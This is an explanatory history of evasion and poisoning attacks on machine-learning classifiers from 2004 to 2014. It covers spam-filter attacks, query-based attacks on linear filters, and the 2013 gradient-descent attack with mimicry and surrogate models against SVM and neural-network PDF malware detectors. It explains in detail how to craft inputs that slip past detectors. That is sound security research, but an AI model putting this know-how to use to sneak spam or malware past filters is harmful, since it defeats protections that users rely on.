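# The parallel discovery of evasion attacks in machine-learning security and deep learning, 2012 to 2014

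## What is an evasion attack, and what was known about such attacks before 2012?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained machine-learning classifier mislabels it. A simple example is a spammer misspelling a telltale word to get an advertisement past a mail filter. In 2013 two groups independently published ways to compute such alterations automatically. Computer-security researchers presented theirs in September and used it against detectors of malicious files. In December Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on deep neural networks for image recognition, reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a photograph. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The security researchers could draw on almost a decade of earlier work, most of it about spam.

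### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and legitimate mail. The designer of a classifier chooses features, which are measurable properties of the input, and writes each input as a list of numbers x. For an email, the list might hold one number per word of a vocabulary, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. For a greyscale image, it holds the brightness of each pixel. A training algorithm then sets the classifier's parameters using examples already labelled with their classes.

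Many two-class classifiers use a discriminant function g(x) to give each input a score, then compare the score with a threshold to choose a label. The security paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, September 2013) sets the threshold at zero, so a score below zero means legitimate (−1) and any other score means malicious (+1). The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. To evade such a classifier, an attacker has to change a malicious input so that it scores below zero but still serves its purpose.

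The gradient of g with respect to the input has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the score rises when that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the score about as much as any step of that length can. Training often uses gradients to fit a model's parameters to fixed data, but the attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the input.

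A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, which gives the score g(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is w for every input, so adding a word with a large negative weight lowers the score of every spam message by the same amount.

A support vector machine (SVM) scores an input x by comparing it with training examples: g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b. Here yᵢ is the label of training example xᵢ, αᵢ is a weight that training assigns to it, and k is the kernel, a measure of similarity. If k is the dot product, the classifier is linear. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), decreases with distance, so nearby training examples count for much more than distant ones and the boundary can curve around clusters of data.

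Neural networks also produce curved boundaries. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, and the next layer combines the results. A deep network has many such layers. In both the RBF machine and the neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, so a change that helps disguise one message may make another more conspicuous.

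Attackers also need a measure of how much they have changed an input. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For yes-or-no word features, the l1 distance is the number of words that differ. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the measure. In an image of 784 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 on either measure. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 7.84 in l1 but only 0.28 in l2.

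An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns a bad boundary. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by rewording a message so that it gets through, or poison the filter by sending mail that its owner will use for retraining. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio and co-authors computed malicious training examples that raised an SVM's error on later inputs.

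### A worked example

In the October keynote lecture *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) illustrated evasion with a stock-tip email from 2007 and a linear spam filter. The filter gives the word "start" a weight of +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" +1 each. The email contains all five, so it scores +6 and is correctly labeled spam. The spammer then changes two of the words to "St4rt" and "b4ng". A reader still understands both, but neither is in the filter's vocabulary, so the score drops to +3. Next, the spammer adds "campus", which is typical of this user's legitimate mail and has a weight of −4. This lowers the score to −1, and the message passes the filter.

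That attack changed three words, but two changes are enough. The same filter gives "university" a weight of −3, so adding "university" and "campus" to the original text, without misspelling anything, lowers the score to 6 − 7 = −1. Anyone who can read the weights can find such combinations by sorting the words by weight. Early research on evasion grew out of attempts to make this search systematic, and then to do it without seeing the weights.

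### Spam filters under attack, 2004 and 2005

Some of the first attacks came from people who built or studied spam filters. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes one called "Bayes vs. Bayes", which John Graham-Cumming presented at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. The attacker trains a second filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then uses it to find words that make spam undetectable by the first. Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu discussed how to exploit the statistical nature of such filters and implemented a simple attack.

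A formal treatment followed in August 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. The classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It estimates how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios as if the words were independent, which makes it a linear classifier. Each change to a message counts as a loss for the adversary, and getting the message through brings a fixed gain.

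Dalvi and colleagues called the adversary's best move the minimum cost camouflage, which is the lowest-cost altered version of the message that the filter accepts. To find it, the adversary must choose the set of changes with the lowest total cost whose combined effect on the score at least closes the gap to the threshold. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But rounding the scores to whole-number steps makes the problem manageable, and when every added word has the same cost, the adversary can just add the most innocent-looking words first.

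Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response. For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would have disguised as that message. The filter is therefore more likely to classify an innocent-looking message as spam if the adversary would disguise a lot of spam that way.

They tested both the attack and the defense on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at ten times the penalty for passing spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. An adversary who could add up to 20 words got all 481 through. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack but harder to defend against, with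 the ordinary filter missing 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missing 164.

The filter recovered under favorable conditions, since each player knew the other's costs and the filter was built to counter the strategy that the adversary used. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding version for several rounds, the contest did not settle. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The filter then treated those words as innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

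Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real attacker rarely has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and observe whether they pass. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal message, xᵃ, that the attacker would most like to send. Any other message x is judged by its weighted l1 distance from the ideal one, Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where the weight aᵢ is larger for features the attacker is less willing to change. The attacker has to find an accepted message at nearly the minimum distance, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier, using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

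They proved that this is possible to any desired accuracy for linear classifiers with continuous features. The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted one until the label flips, which shows that the last feature changed affects the classification. Starting near the boundary, the attacker then changes each of the other features in turn and measures how much it must change before the label flips again, which gives that feature's relative weight. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

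Yes-or-no features are harder because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Their attack still works if every change counts equally. It starts with the accepted message, treated as a heavily edited version of the spam. It undoes edits one at a time, replaces pairs of edits with a single new one, keeps only changes that let the message still pass, and stops when neither step helps. The result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes.

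Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled by hand. Using a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack changed 23 words to beat naive Bayes and 10 to beat the maximum-entropy filter. Both medians were within 17% of the true minimum, and no successful run exceeded the minimum by more than half. The attack needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum-entropy filter. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to about 25,000 and 10,000. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attack never found a first word that mattered, and the medians exclude those runs. An attacker could therefore usually beat a linear filter without seeing its weights,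 though a mail provider might well notice tens of thousands of test messages.

### A taxonomy and a worst case, 2006

Nearly all the examples so far have involved spam, but Barreno and colleagues, at Berkeley, considered learning systems in general. Their running example was a system that monitors network traffic for intrusions. They classified attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it does not. It can be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. It violates integrity by letting intrusions through, or availability by producing so many errors of every kind that the system becomes useless. In these terms, evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, and poisoning is a causative attack.

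*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* analysed poisoning mathematically, but not evasion. Barreno and colleagues considered a detector that draws a sphere around normal data, flags whatever falls outside, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can drag the sphere towards a forbidden point by planting data at the sphere's edge. To move the centre by D times the radius, the attacker must plant at least e^(D−1) points, however many rounds of retraining the attack takes. A shift of five radii thus needs at least 55 points. Barreno and colleagues described their section on defences as speculative. In a later discussion of secrecy, they considered algorithms that first translate the input into an abstract space and classify it there. They suggested that an attacker who knew the boundary in that space might still find it computationally difficult to construct an input that lands on the wrong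 side.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, approached the problem from robust statistics, with broken sensors and dead camera pixels in mind as much as spammers. They assumed that up to K features of any input might become zero after training, and they looked for the linear classifier that does best when the worst possible K features are deleted. For a given set of weights, the worst case is easy to find because it deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct label. They built this deletion into the training of a linear SVM and showed that the resulting problem is still a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

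Their experiments included MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. When the imaginary opponent deleted the 50 most damaging pixels, an eight came to look like a five and a nine like a seven. These changes were plainly visible, and they worked by making the image really resemble the other digit. In the tests of accuracy, however, Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels at random. Their classifier lost less accuracy than an ordinary linear SVM as they deleted more pixels. This is good evidence of robustness to failing sensors but only indirect evidence of robustness to an attacker. They did not know how to extend the method to SVMs with nonlinear kernels and left that as a challenge.

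### The workshops

By 2007, six years before Szegedy and colleagues' paper, enough people were working on such problems to hold a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It was called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. Its organisers wanted to find out whether learning could work well against adversaries at all, and to draw the NIPS community's attention to computer security.

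AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, became the regular venue for this research. Biggio's keynote lists its first edition under 2004–2006, but the computer-science bibliography dblp dates it to 27 October 2008, in Alexandria, Virginia. The 2008 date is consistent with Biggio and Roli (2017), a history of the field also titled *Wild Patterns*, like the keynote, which counts the 2017 edition as the tenth. The first programme included papers on captchas and privacy policies, as well as a position paper by Barreno and others on open problems in the security of learning. An invited talk at the 2010 edition grew into Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which used its title as the name of "an emerging field of study".

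Biggio and Roli also list a "2013 Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop". According to Dagstuhl's page, the workshop was held at this German conference centre from 9 to 14 September 2012, and its report and manifesto were published in 2013. Six of the eight people who wrote the September 2013 evasion paper attended (Biggio, Giacinto, Laskov, Nelson, Roli and Šrndić), as did Lowd. In the manifesto, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) still called the study of learning in adversarial environments an emerging discipline and noted how little work offered provable guarantees against attack. They mentioned computer vision, chiefly for biometrics such as face or fingerprint recognition, among possible applications outside the usual scope of computer security.

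### Linear and nonlinear classifiers around 2012

Security researchers knew by this time that linear classifiers were easy to evade, with or without access to the weights, but they knew much less about other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that earlier work on evasion had covered only linear and "convex-inducing" classifiers. In a convex-inducing classifier, one of the two classes fills a region without dents or holes. Neural networks and SVMs with an RBF kernel need not have such a region. Dalvi and colleagues had listed SVMs as future work.

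There was some reason to hope that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. An attacker facing a linear filter can use one list of good and bad words for every message. With a curved boundary, no single list works for every message, and the attacker cannot read the useful changes off the parameters. Barreno and colleagues had suggested something close to this in 2006 about abstract spaces. But the hope also rested partly on the fact that no one had tried a serious attack. The first contrary results were published in 2013. Lowd reports that this work, done with Stevens, found similar weaknesses in classifiers that combine several linear boundaries.

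The most encouraging evidence came from Šrndić and Laskov (2013). In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, their nonlinear detector withstood an attack that often defeated a linear one. They attributed the difference to a nonlinear transformation that is hard to invert, but admitted that they had no rigorous mathematical explanation for it. Biggio quotes this admission in the keynote.

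## How does the 2013 gradient attack on SVMs and neural networks work?

The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in September 2013 starts from a malicious input and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the classifier's score fastest. It keeps the total change within a fixed limit and stops when the score no longer falls. The method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including SVMs with nonlinear kernels and neural networks. Parts of it came from the group's own work on poisoning and from a paper about brain scans.

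### From poisoning to evasion

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used gradients to attack SVMs at training time. Their attacker adds one mislabelled point to the training data, placed to do the most harm. They measured harm on a separate set of examples using the hinge loss, a penalty that grows as examples fall further on the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker copies an ordinary example, flips its label, and repeatedly moves it a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, until the loss hardly rises any more.

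Moving the planted point changes the trained SVM. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved this problem using the equations that any optimally trained SVM satisfies, which let them calculate how much the weights αᵢ and the constant b must shift for the equations to keep holding as the point moves slightly. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one planted point to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

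Evasion needs a simpler calculation because the classifier stays fixed and only the input changes. The 2012 paper's conclusion suggested that the same kind of calculation might help with evasion.

In February 2013, Šrndić and Laskov presented their PDF detector at NDSS, a security conference. Its features recorded which structural paths a file contains, such as a path to JavaScript that runs when the file opens. Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add content but not remove any. They found that adding the features with the most negative weights evaded a linear SVM but did not work on an SVM with an RBF kernel, so they tried what they considered the strongest disguise available. They took the file that that SVM most confidently classified as benign and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files.

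The number of malicious files that the RBF machine missed rose from 28 to 30. The paper gives this increase as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. For the linear SVM, it reports a figure of about 50%, described in one place as the detection accuracy and in another as the attack's success rate. Because half the test set was benign, 50% accuracy could mean that nearly every malicious file got through. On either reading, the linear SVM was far more vulnerable than the RBF machine, a difference Šrndić and Laskov attribute to nonlinearity.

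But the disguise was not based on the shape of the RBF SVM's scoring function. An RBF kernel depends on the distance between files, and each doctored file kept all its malicious paths, so it could still be far from the benign file it imitated. The experiment therefore showed only that this disguise failed, not that the classifier was hard to evade.

Several years later, Biggio and Roli recalled that reading this study made them ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. Their answer was to follow the gradient. But the September 2013 paper cites the PDF study only on the structure of PDF files and the difficulty of removing content, and does not mention its claim about robustness. Šrndić and Laskov co-authored the September paper, so they helped test their own conclusion.

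### An idea from brain imaging

Biggio and colleagues credit a technique called discriminative directions as their inspiration. More than a decade earlier, Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* studied how the hippocampus, a brain structure, differs in shape between people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. Golland trained an RBF classifier to separate the two groups, but it gave doctors no description of the difference. Golland therefore looked for the change that would make a given shape look more like the other group's without adding anything irrelevant, and displayed it as a coloured deformation on the surface of the shape.

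An SVM with a kernel implicitly maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a higher-dimensional space and draws a flat boundary there. Its score is w·Φ(x) + b, so only the component of a movement along w affects the score, and Golland treated the rest as irrelevant. Most points in the larger space do not correspond to any input, so one cannot just move along w. Golland looked for the tiny change to x that moves Φ(x) in a direction as close as possible to w.

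In general, finding that step means solving an eigenvector problem at every input. The linear and RBF kernels stretch small steps equally in all directions, so the best step is simply along the gradient of the score. For polynomial kernels of degree two or more, the best step can point in a different direction from the gradient. Biggio and colleagues follow the gradient in every case, so with a polynomial kernel their attack is not quite Golland's method.

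Golland's paper had no adversary and considered only infinitesimal steps. Golland recommended examining inputs close to the boundary, where the classifier is most informative about the difference between the classes. In one illustration, the gradient far from the boundary was about a tenth as large as at the boundary, and its arrows were too short to see. An attacker has to start from whatever malicious input is available, which may well be that far from the boundary.

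Šrndić and Laskov called the SVM with an RBF kernel almost impossible to interpret, and they suspected that classifiers that are easy to explain are also easy to evade. Golland had already shown how to interpret an RBF SVM one input at a time. That is enough for a spammer or malware writer, who only has to disguise one particular input.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Biggio and colleagues begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The attacker's goal is to give one malicious input the lowest possible score. Any score below zero would get the input through, but the defender could catch inputs just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore moves the input as far into the legitimate class as the threat model allows. This is a maximum-confidence attack, unlike a minimum-distance attack, which makes the smallest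 change that alters the label.

The attacker can change the input only up to a distance budget, written d_max. How to measure distance depends on the application. For spam it might be the number of altered words, since a message with too many changes no longer gets its point across. With x⁰ as the original input, the attacker's problem is:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The attack can also include constraints for particular kinds of data, such as keeping each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. A classifier's designer can raise d_max step by step to see how quickly detection gets worse and to compare designs.

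In the perfect-knowledge setting, the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and all its trained parameters, and so can compute g and its gradient exactly. In the limited-knowledge setting, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the parameters nor the training data.

### The descent algorithm

The algorithm needs a step size t and a small number ε that determines when to stop. In its basic form it runs as follows:

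1. Start at the original malicious input x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰ or breaks another constraint, project it back onto the boundary of the permitted region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a step lowers the score by less than ε.

The scaling in step 2 makes every move the same length, however steep the score is. The projection in step 4 lets the search continue along the edge of the permitted region after the budget has run out.

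The stopping test in the published algorithm has its sign reversed. It ends the loop when the new objective value minus the old one is less than ε, which is true whenever the value falls, so a literal implementation would stop after its first successful step. The same test is correct in the 2012 poisoning algorithm, where the attacker wants the value to rise. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later book chapter by the same group, repeats the error. The experiments evidently did not use the test as printed, since one attack on a handwritten digit ran for 500 iterations.

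Lowd and Meek's guarantees for linear filters do not carry over to nonlinear classifiers, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The 2014 chapter describes the maximum-confidence setting as a worst-case bound for the classifier, which holds only if the attacker finds the global minimum. If gradient descent fails to evade the classifier, a better search might still succeed.

### Gradients for three kinds of classifier

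With a linear classifier, whose gradient is always w, the attack pushes in the same direction throughout.

An SVM's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of its kernel:

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

With the RBF kernel, ∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ). A step against ∇g therefore combines a push away from each malicious training example with a pull towards each legitimate one. Each push or pull is strongest at a distance of 1/√(2γ) and shrinks quickly beyond it. Far from all the training data, the gradient is nearly zero and gives the attacker little guidance.

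The neural network in the 2013 paper has a single hidden layer of m units. If δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, wₖ the weight on that output, and vₖᵢ the weight from feature i to unit k, then the chain rule gives:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

The network's output g runs from 0 to 1, so it never falls below the zero threshold in the paper's general formulation. Subtracting a suitable threshold from the output fixes this without changing the gradient.

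The factor g(1 − g) is at most 0.25, and it shrinks to about 0.001 when the network gives a malicious input a score of 0.999. It multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so scaling the gradient to length 1 cancels it. But the attack stops when a step lowers the score by less than ε, which can happen near 0.999 even if the step is in the right direction. The factors δₖ(1 − δₖ) can also become tiny. Biggio and colleagues found that on many malicious files the plain attack could not get started against their networks.

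### A worked example

Consider an RBF machine with only two training examples, a malicious one at a = (0, 0) and a legitimate one at b = (2, 0). With γ and both weights equal to 1 and no constant, the score is:

g(x) = exp(−|x − a|²) − exp(−|x − b|²)

The score is positive wherever a is nearer than b, so the boundary is the vertical line through (1, 0).

Suppose the attacker's input is at (0.5, 0). Its score is 0.779 − 0.105, or about 0.67, which is firmly malicious. The first entry of the gradient is about −1.095 and the second is zero, so the score falls fastest when the input moves right. A step of length 0.6 moves the input to (1.1, 0), where its score is about −0.15 and the classifier labels it legitimate.

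A maximum-confidence attacker keeps going. The second step leads to (1.7, 0), which is 1.2 from the start. If the budget is 1 in straight-line distance, the projection brings the point back to (1.5, 0), where the score is about −0.67. An attacker who wanted the smallest change could have stopped just beyond (1, 0), after moving slightly more than 0.5. But a defender who lowered the threshold to −0.1 would catch that input and still miss the one at (1.5, 0).

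Suppose the attacker starts at (−3, 0). The score there is only 0.00012, close to the boundary value of zero, but the first entry of the gradient is about +0.0007, so descent moves the point left, away from the legitimate example. At (−3.6, 0) the score has dropped to about 0.000002. Every point on that side is nearer to a than to b, so the score can keep shrinking without ever becoming negative, and the search stops with the input still labelled malicious.

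This can happen even from a nearby start. The score is shaped like a hill centred very close to a, and descent goes down whichever side it starts on. From (−0.5, 0), where the score is 0.78, it also goes left and fails.

### The mimicry term

To keep the search out of such empty regions, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective, which draws the input towards places where legitimate samples are common:

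F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. Each contributes k((x − xᵢ)/h) = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), which is largest when x is at the sample, and the average of these contributions estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around x. The bandwidth h sets how quickly a contribution falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of this density term. The attacker now minimises F with the same budget and algorithm as before, and setting λ to zero gives the original attack.

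Biggio and colleagues call the addition the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. Šrndić and Laskov had also tried a form of mimicry, but theirs copied one benign file wholesale and ignored the classifier's score. The 2013 attack accounts for both the score and the resemblance to benign samples at every step.

The two-point example has one legitimate sample, b. With squared distance and h = 10, the bump is wide enough to slope noticeably even at (−3, 0). If λ is 20, the first entry of the gradient of F there is about −1.64, so descent now moves the point right. Seven steps of 0.6 bring it to (1.2, 0), where g is about −0.29 and the classifier labels it legitimate.

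On the way, the point passes over the malicious example, where g reaches 0.98. An attacker with a budget of 3 would have to stop there, with a far more suspicious input than at the start. Biggio and colleagues warn that mimicry follows a less direct path and may need more changes to reach the same score, although it is more likely to evade detection.

The choice of λ also matters. With λ = 1, the point moves right but gets stuck near (−1.7, 0), where the slope of the malicious hill balances the pull of the legitimate sample. As a rule of thumb, Biggio and colleagues say that λ/(nh) should be at least comparable to the range of g. In the example, g has a range of about 2, n = 1 and h = 10, which gives λ = 20. For PDF files, they used h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest legitimate samples, so they set λ to 500.

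Empty regions can also help the attacker. If the boundary encloses the malicious class, the input only has to leave that class and need not resemble anything legitimate. Biggio and colleagues call thinly populated regions that a classifier labels legitimate "blind spots". If the boundary encloses the legitimate class instead, the space outside it counts as malicious, and plain gradient descent can fail to reach the legitimate region.

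Subtracting 0.01 from the score in the example creates such a blind spot, because everything far to the left then scores below zero. Starting from (−1.5, 0), plain descent succeeds by moving the point about 0.65 to the left. With λ = 20, the mimicry term moves the point right instead, and it must travel about 2.5 to cross the boundary. According to the 2014 chapter, mimicry can make the attack overlook such openings, which matters most when the budget is tight.

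### Whole numbers and files that can only grow

The points in the example can move by any amount in any direction, but changes to a PDF file are more restricted. Biggio and colleagues represent each file by how often certain keywords occur in it, so every feature is a whole number. Removing an embedded object may break the file, but adding one is easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. They therefore require that no count fall below its original value, x⁰ ≤ x, and measure distance in l1. The distance limit d_max is then the maximum number of keywords the attacker may add.

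A step of fixed length along the gradient would usually produce fractions of keywords, so the attack uses the gradient to choose among permitted changes. It picks the one that best matches the direction of descent, then checks that the change lowers the objective. This avoids computing the objective for every permitted small change. If each change adds or removes one keyword, the attack chooses the feature with the largest gradient entry, in absolute value, among those the attacker can usefully change.

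For example, suppose the gradient entries for three keywords are +0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. Removing an occurrence of the first keyword would lower the score most, but the constraint forbids this if the file contains only the original occurrences. In that case, the attacker adds one occurrence of the third keyword and computes the gradient again. Against a linear classifier, the attack keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches the maximum, which Biggio and colleagues set at 100, and then adds the next best keyword.

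The algorithm produces a list of numbers, and the attacker still needs a working file that matches it. This is straightforward for keyword counts, since the attacker can insert the missing keywords. It is much harder for features such as counts of short overlapping byte sequences, because one insertion changes several counts at once. Biggio and colleagues suggest changing the file itself at every step and choosing the version whose features are closest to the point the gradient step reaches, but they do not test this in the 2013 paper.

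### Attacking a classifier the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker with limited knowledge cannot compute g, so they use the score ĝ of a surrogate classifier instead. To build the surrogate, they collect samples from a similar source, such as other people's spam and legitimate mail, and use them to train a classifier of the same type as the target. They then run the descent algorithm on ĝ and submit the finished input to the real system. The attack works if the input transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

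Biggio and colleagues recommend labelling the samples by submitting them to the target where possible, because the surrogate should copy the target's mistakes too. For example, anyone with an account at a mail provider can see which messages its filter blocks. An attacker who can't query the target has to use the true labels, and according to the 2014 chapter, the surrogate may then be a poor copy unless the target is very accurate.

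By drawing the input towards known legitimate samples, the mimicry term also keeps it where the surrogate is more reliable. Two classifiers trained on different samples are likely to agree where data is plentiful. In empty regions, little data constrains either one, so a low surrogate score there is weak evidence of how the target will score the input.

The idea of a surrogate predated the September 2013 paper. The poisoning paper had suggested that an attacker without the real training data could use a substitute set, and in February Šrndić and Laskov had pointed out that an attacker could collect similar files and train a good approximation of their classifier. The September paper put this into practice by running the gradient attack on surrogates and testing the results on the real targets.

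In the 2013 surrogate attack, the attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier, and could draw samples from the same distribution as the target's training data. The following year, Šrndić and Laskov argued in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* that the surrogate need not be the same type as the target, because many learning methods pick up the same general statistical properties of the data. An attacker can therefore target classifiers such as decision trees, whose scores jump between values and have no useful gradient, by running the descent on a smooth surrogate and submitting the result to the tree.

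## What did the security researchers' experiments show?

Biggio and colleagues tested the gradient attack on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. They called the digits a toy example, useful because a reader can see what the attack does to an image. In the main test, on PDF files, the attack usually got past SVMs after a few changes, even when the attacker could not inspect the trained classifier. It mostly failed against neural networks without the mimicry term, which gave it a direction to follow.

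### Turning a three into a seven

For the digit test, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen MNIST images to tell threes from sevens. They then used perfect knowledge of the classifier to attack a three it had classified correctly. Each step of the attack changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, where black and white are 255 levels apart. They limited the total change to 5,000 levels, or 500 steps, which is enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white or to change every pixel by about 6 levels.

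Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the SVM classified the image as a seven. Even after 500 steps, the image only weakly resembled a seven, because the attack had worked by making it less like a three. With the mimicry term at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, but the final image looked like a mixture of a three and a seven. (The caption in the 2013 paper mistakenly gives λ = 0 for both versions, which *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* corrects.) Biggio and colleagues noted that mimicry was not worth using here, since the attack already succeeded easily without it.

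The digit experiment illustrated the attack on a single starting image and reported no success rate. The attack limited only the total size of its changes, so they could be visible to a human viewer. The SVM was linear (although Biggio's keynote describes it as having an RBF kernel), so the experiment provides no evidence about nonlinear classifiers.

### How the PDF test worked

The PDF study used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign files from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times and averaged the results. Each run used about 100 features, all keyword counts. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but could not remove any.

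A detector can catch more malware by flagging more files, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate constant. Biggio and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured what share of the malicious files it missed. That rate is realistic for a malware detector but demanding for so small a collection, because each test set held roughly 250 benign files and the threshold therefore allowed only about one false alarm.

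In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker trained a surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labeled them with the target's own classifications. The true labels worked about as well because the targets classified almost every unaltered file correctly. Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates for each target and each split. They drew the surrogates' files from the test half of the same collection, so the attacker's data closely matched the target's. A real attacker might have data that matches less closely.

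### Linear and RBF machines

Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM, regardless of how heavily training penalised errors. In most cases the first keyword added was /Linearized, which marks files arranged for fast viewing over the web.

Attackers had to add somewhat more keywords to evade SVMs with an RBF kernel, but these SVMs also missed a larger share of files as keywords were added. Biggio and colleagues tried several values of γ, which sets how quickly the kernel's similarity falls with distance, and found the same general pattern.

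These results cast doubt on the explanation that Šrndić and Laskov had given in February 2013, when their RBF detector resisted a disguise that defeated a linear detector. The September study used different features and files, so it did not retest the RBF detector, but it showed that a nonlinear kernel was not enough to protect a classifier. Biggio and Roli later called the February explanation wrong.

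Working from a surrogate cost the attacker little. Evasion rates were only slightly lower than with perfect knowledge, against both linear and RBF machines.

The mimicry term made attacks on linear SVMs less successful, because the indirect route used up more of the budget. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, it significantly raised the evasion rate when the attacker had perfect knowledge, so some of that machine's apparent resistance had come from the plain attack getting stuck. When the attacker used a surrogate, the term brought no significant gain against RBF SVMs. This is a little surprising, since one reason for adding it was to keep the attack in regions where the surrogate was reliable.

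Besides /Linearized, the attacks most often added /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout, which occur mainly in legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues explained how an attacker could add several of these to a real file, for example by inserting comments or new pages. They doubted that a detector could rely on a PDF's structure alone.

But the experiment changed lists of keyword counts, and Biggio and colleagues did not report building the altered files and checking that the malware still ran. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, most optimisation-based attacks stop at this point.

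### Why did the neural networks seem safer?

Biggio and colleagues tested single-hidden-layer networks with different numbers of hidden units. The networks seemed "much more robust" to plain gradient descent than the SVMs did. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without evading the detector.

Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the network's score. Far from the decision boundary, adding a keyword hardly changed the score, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the search little direction. When they added the mimicry term, evasion rates rose clearly, both with perfect knowledge and with a surrogate. Because the networks had not changed, plain gradient descent must have missed evasive inputs that were within the budget.

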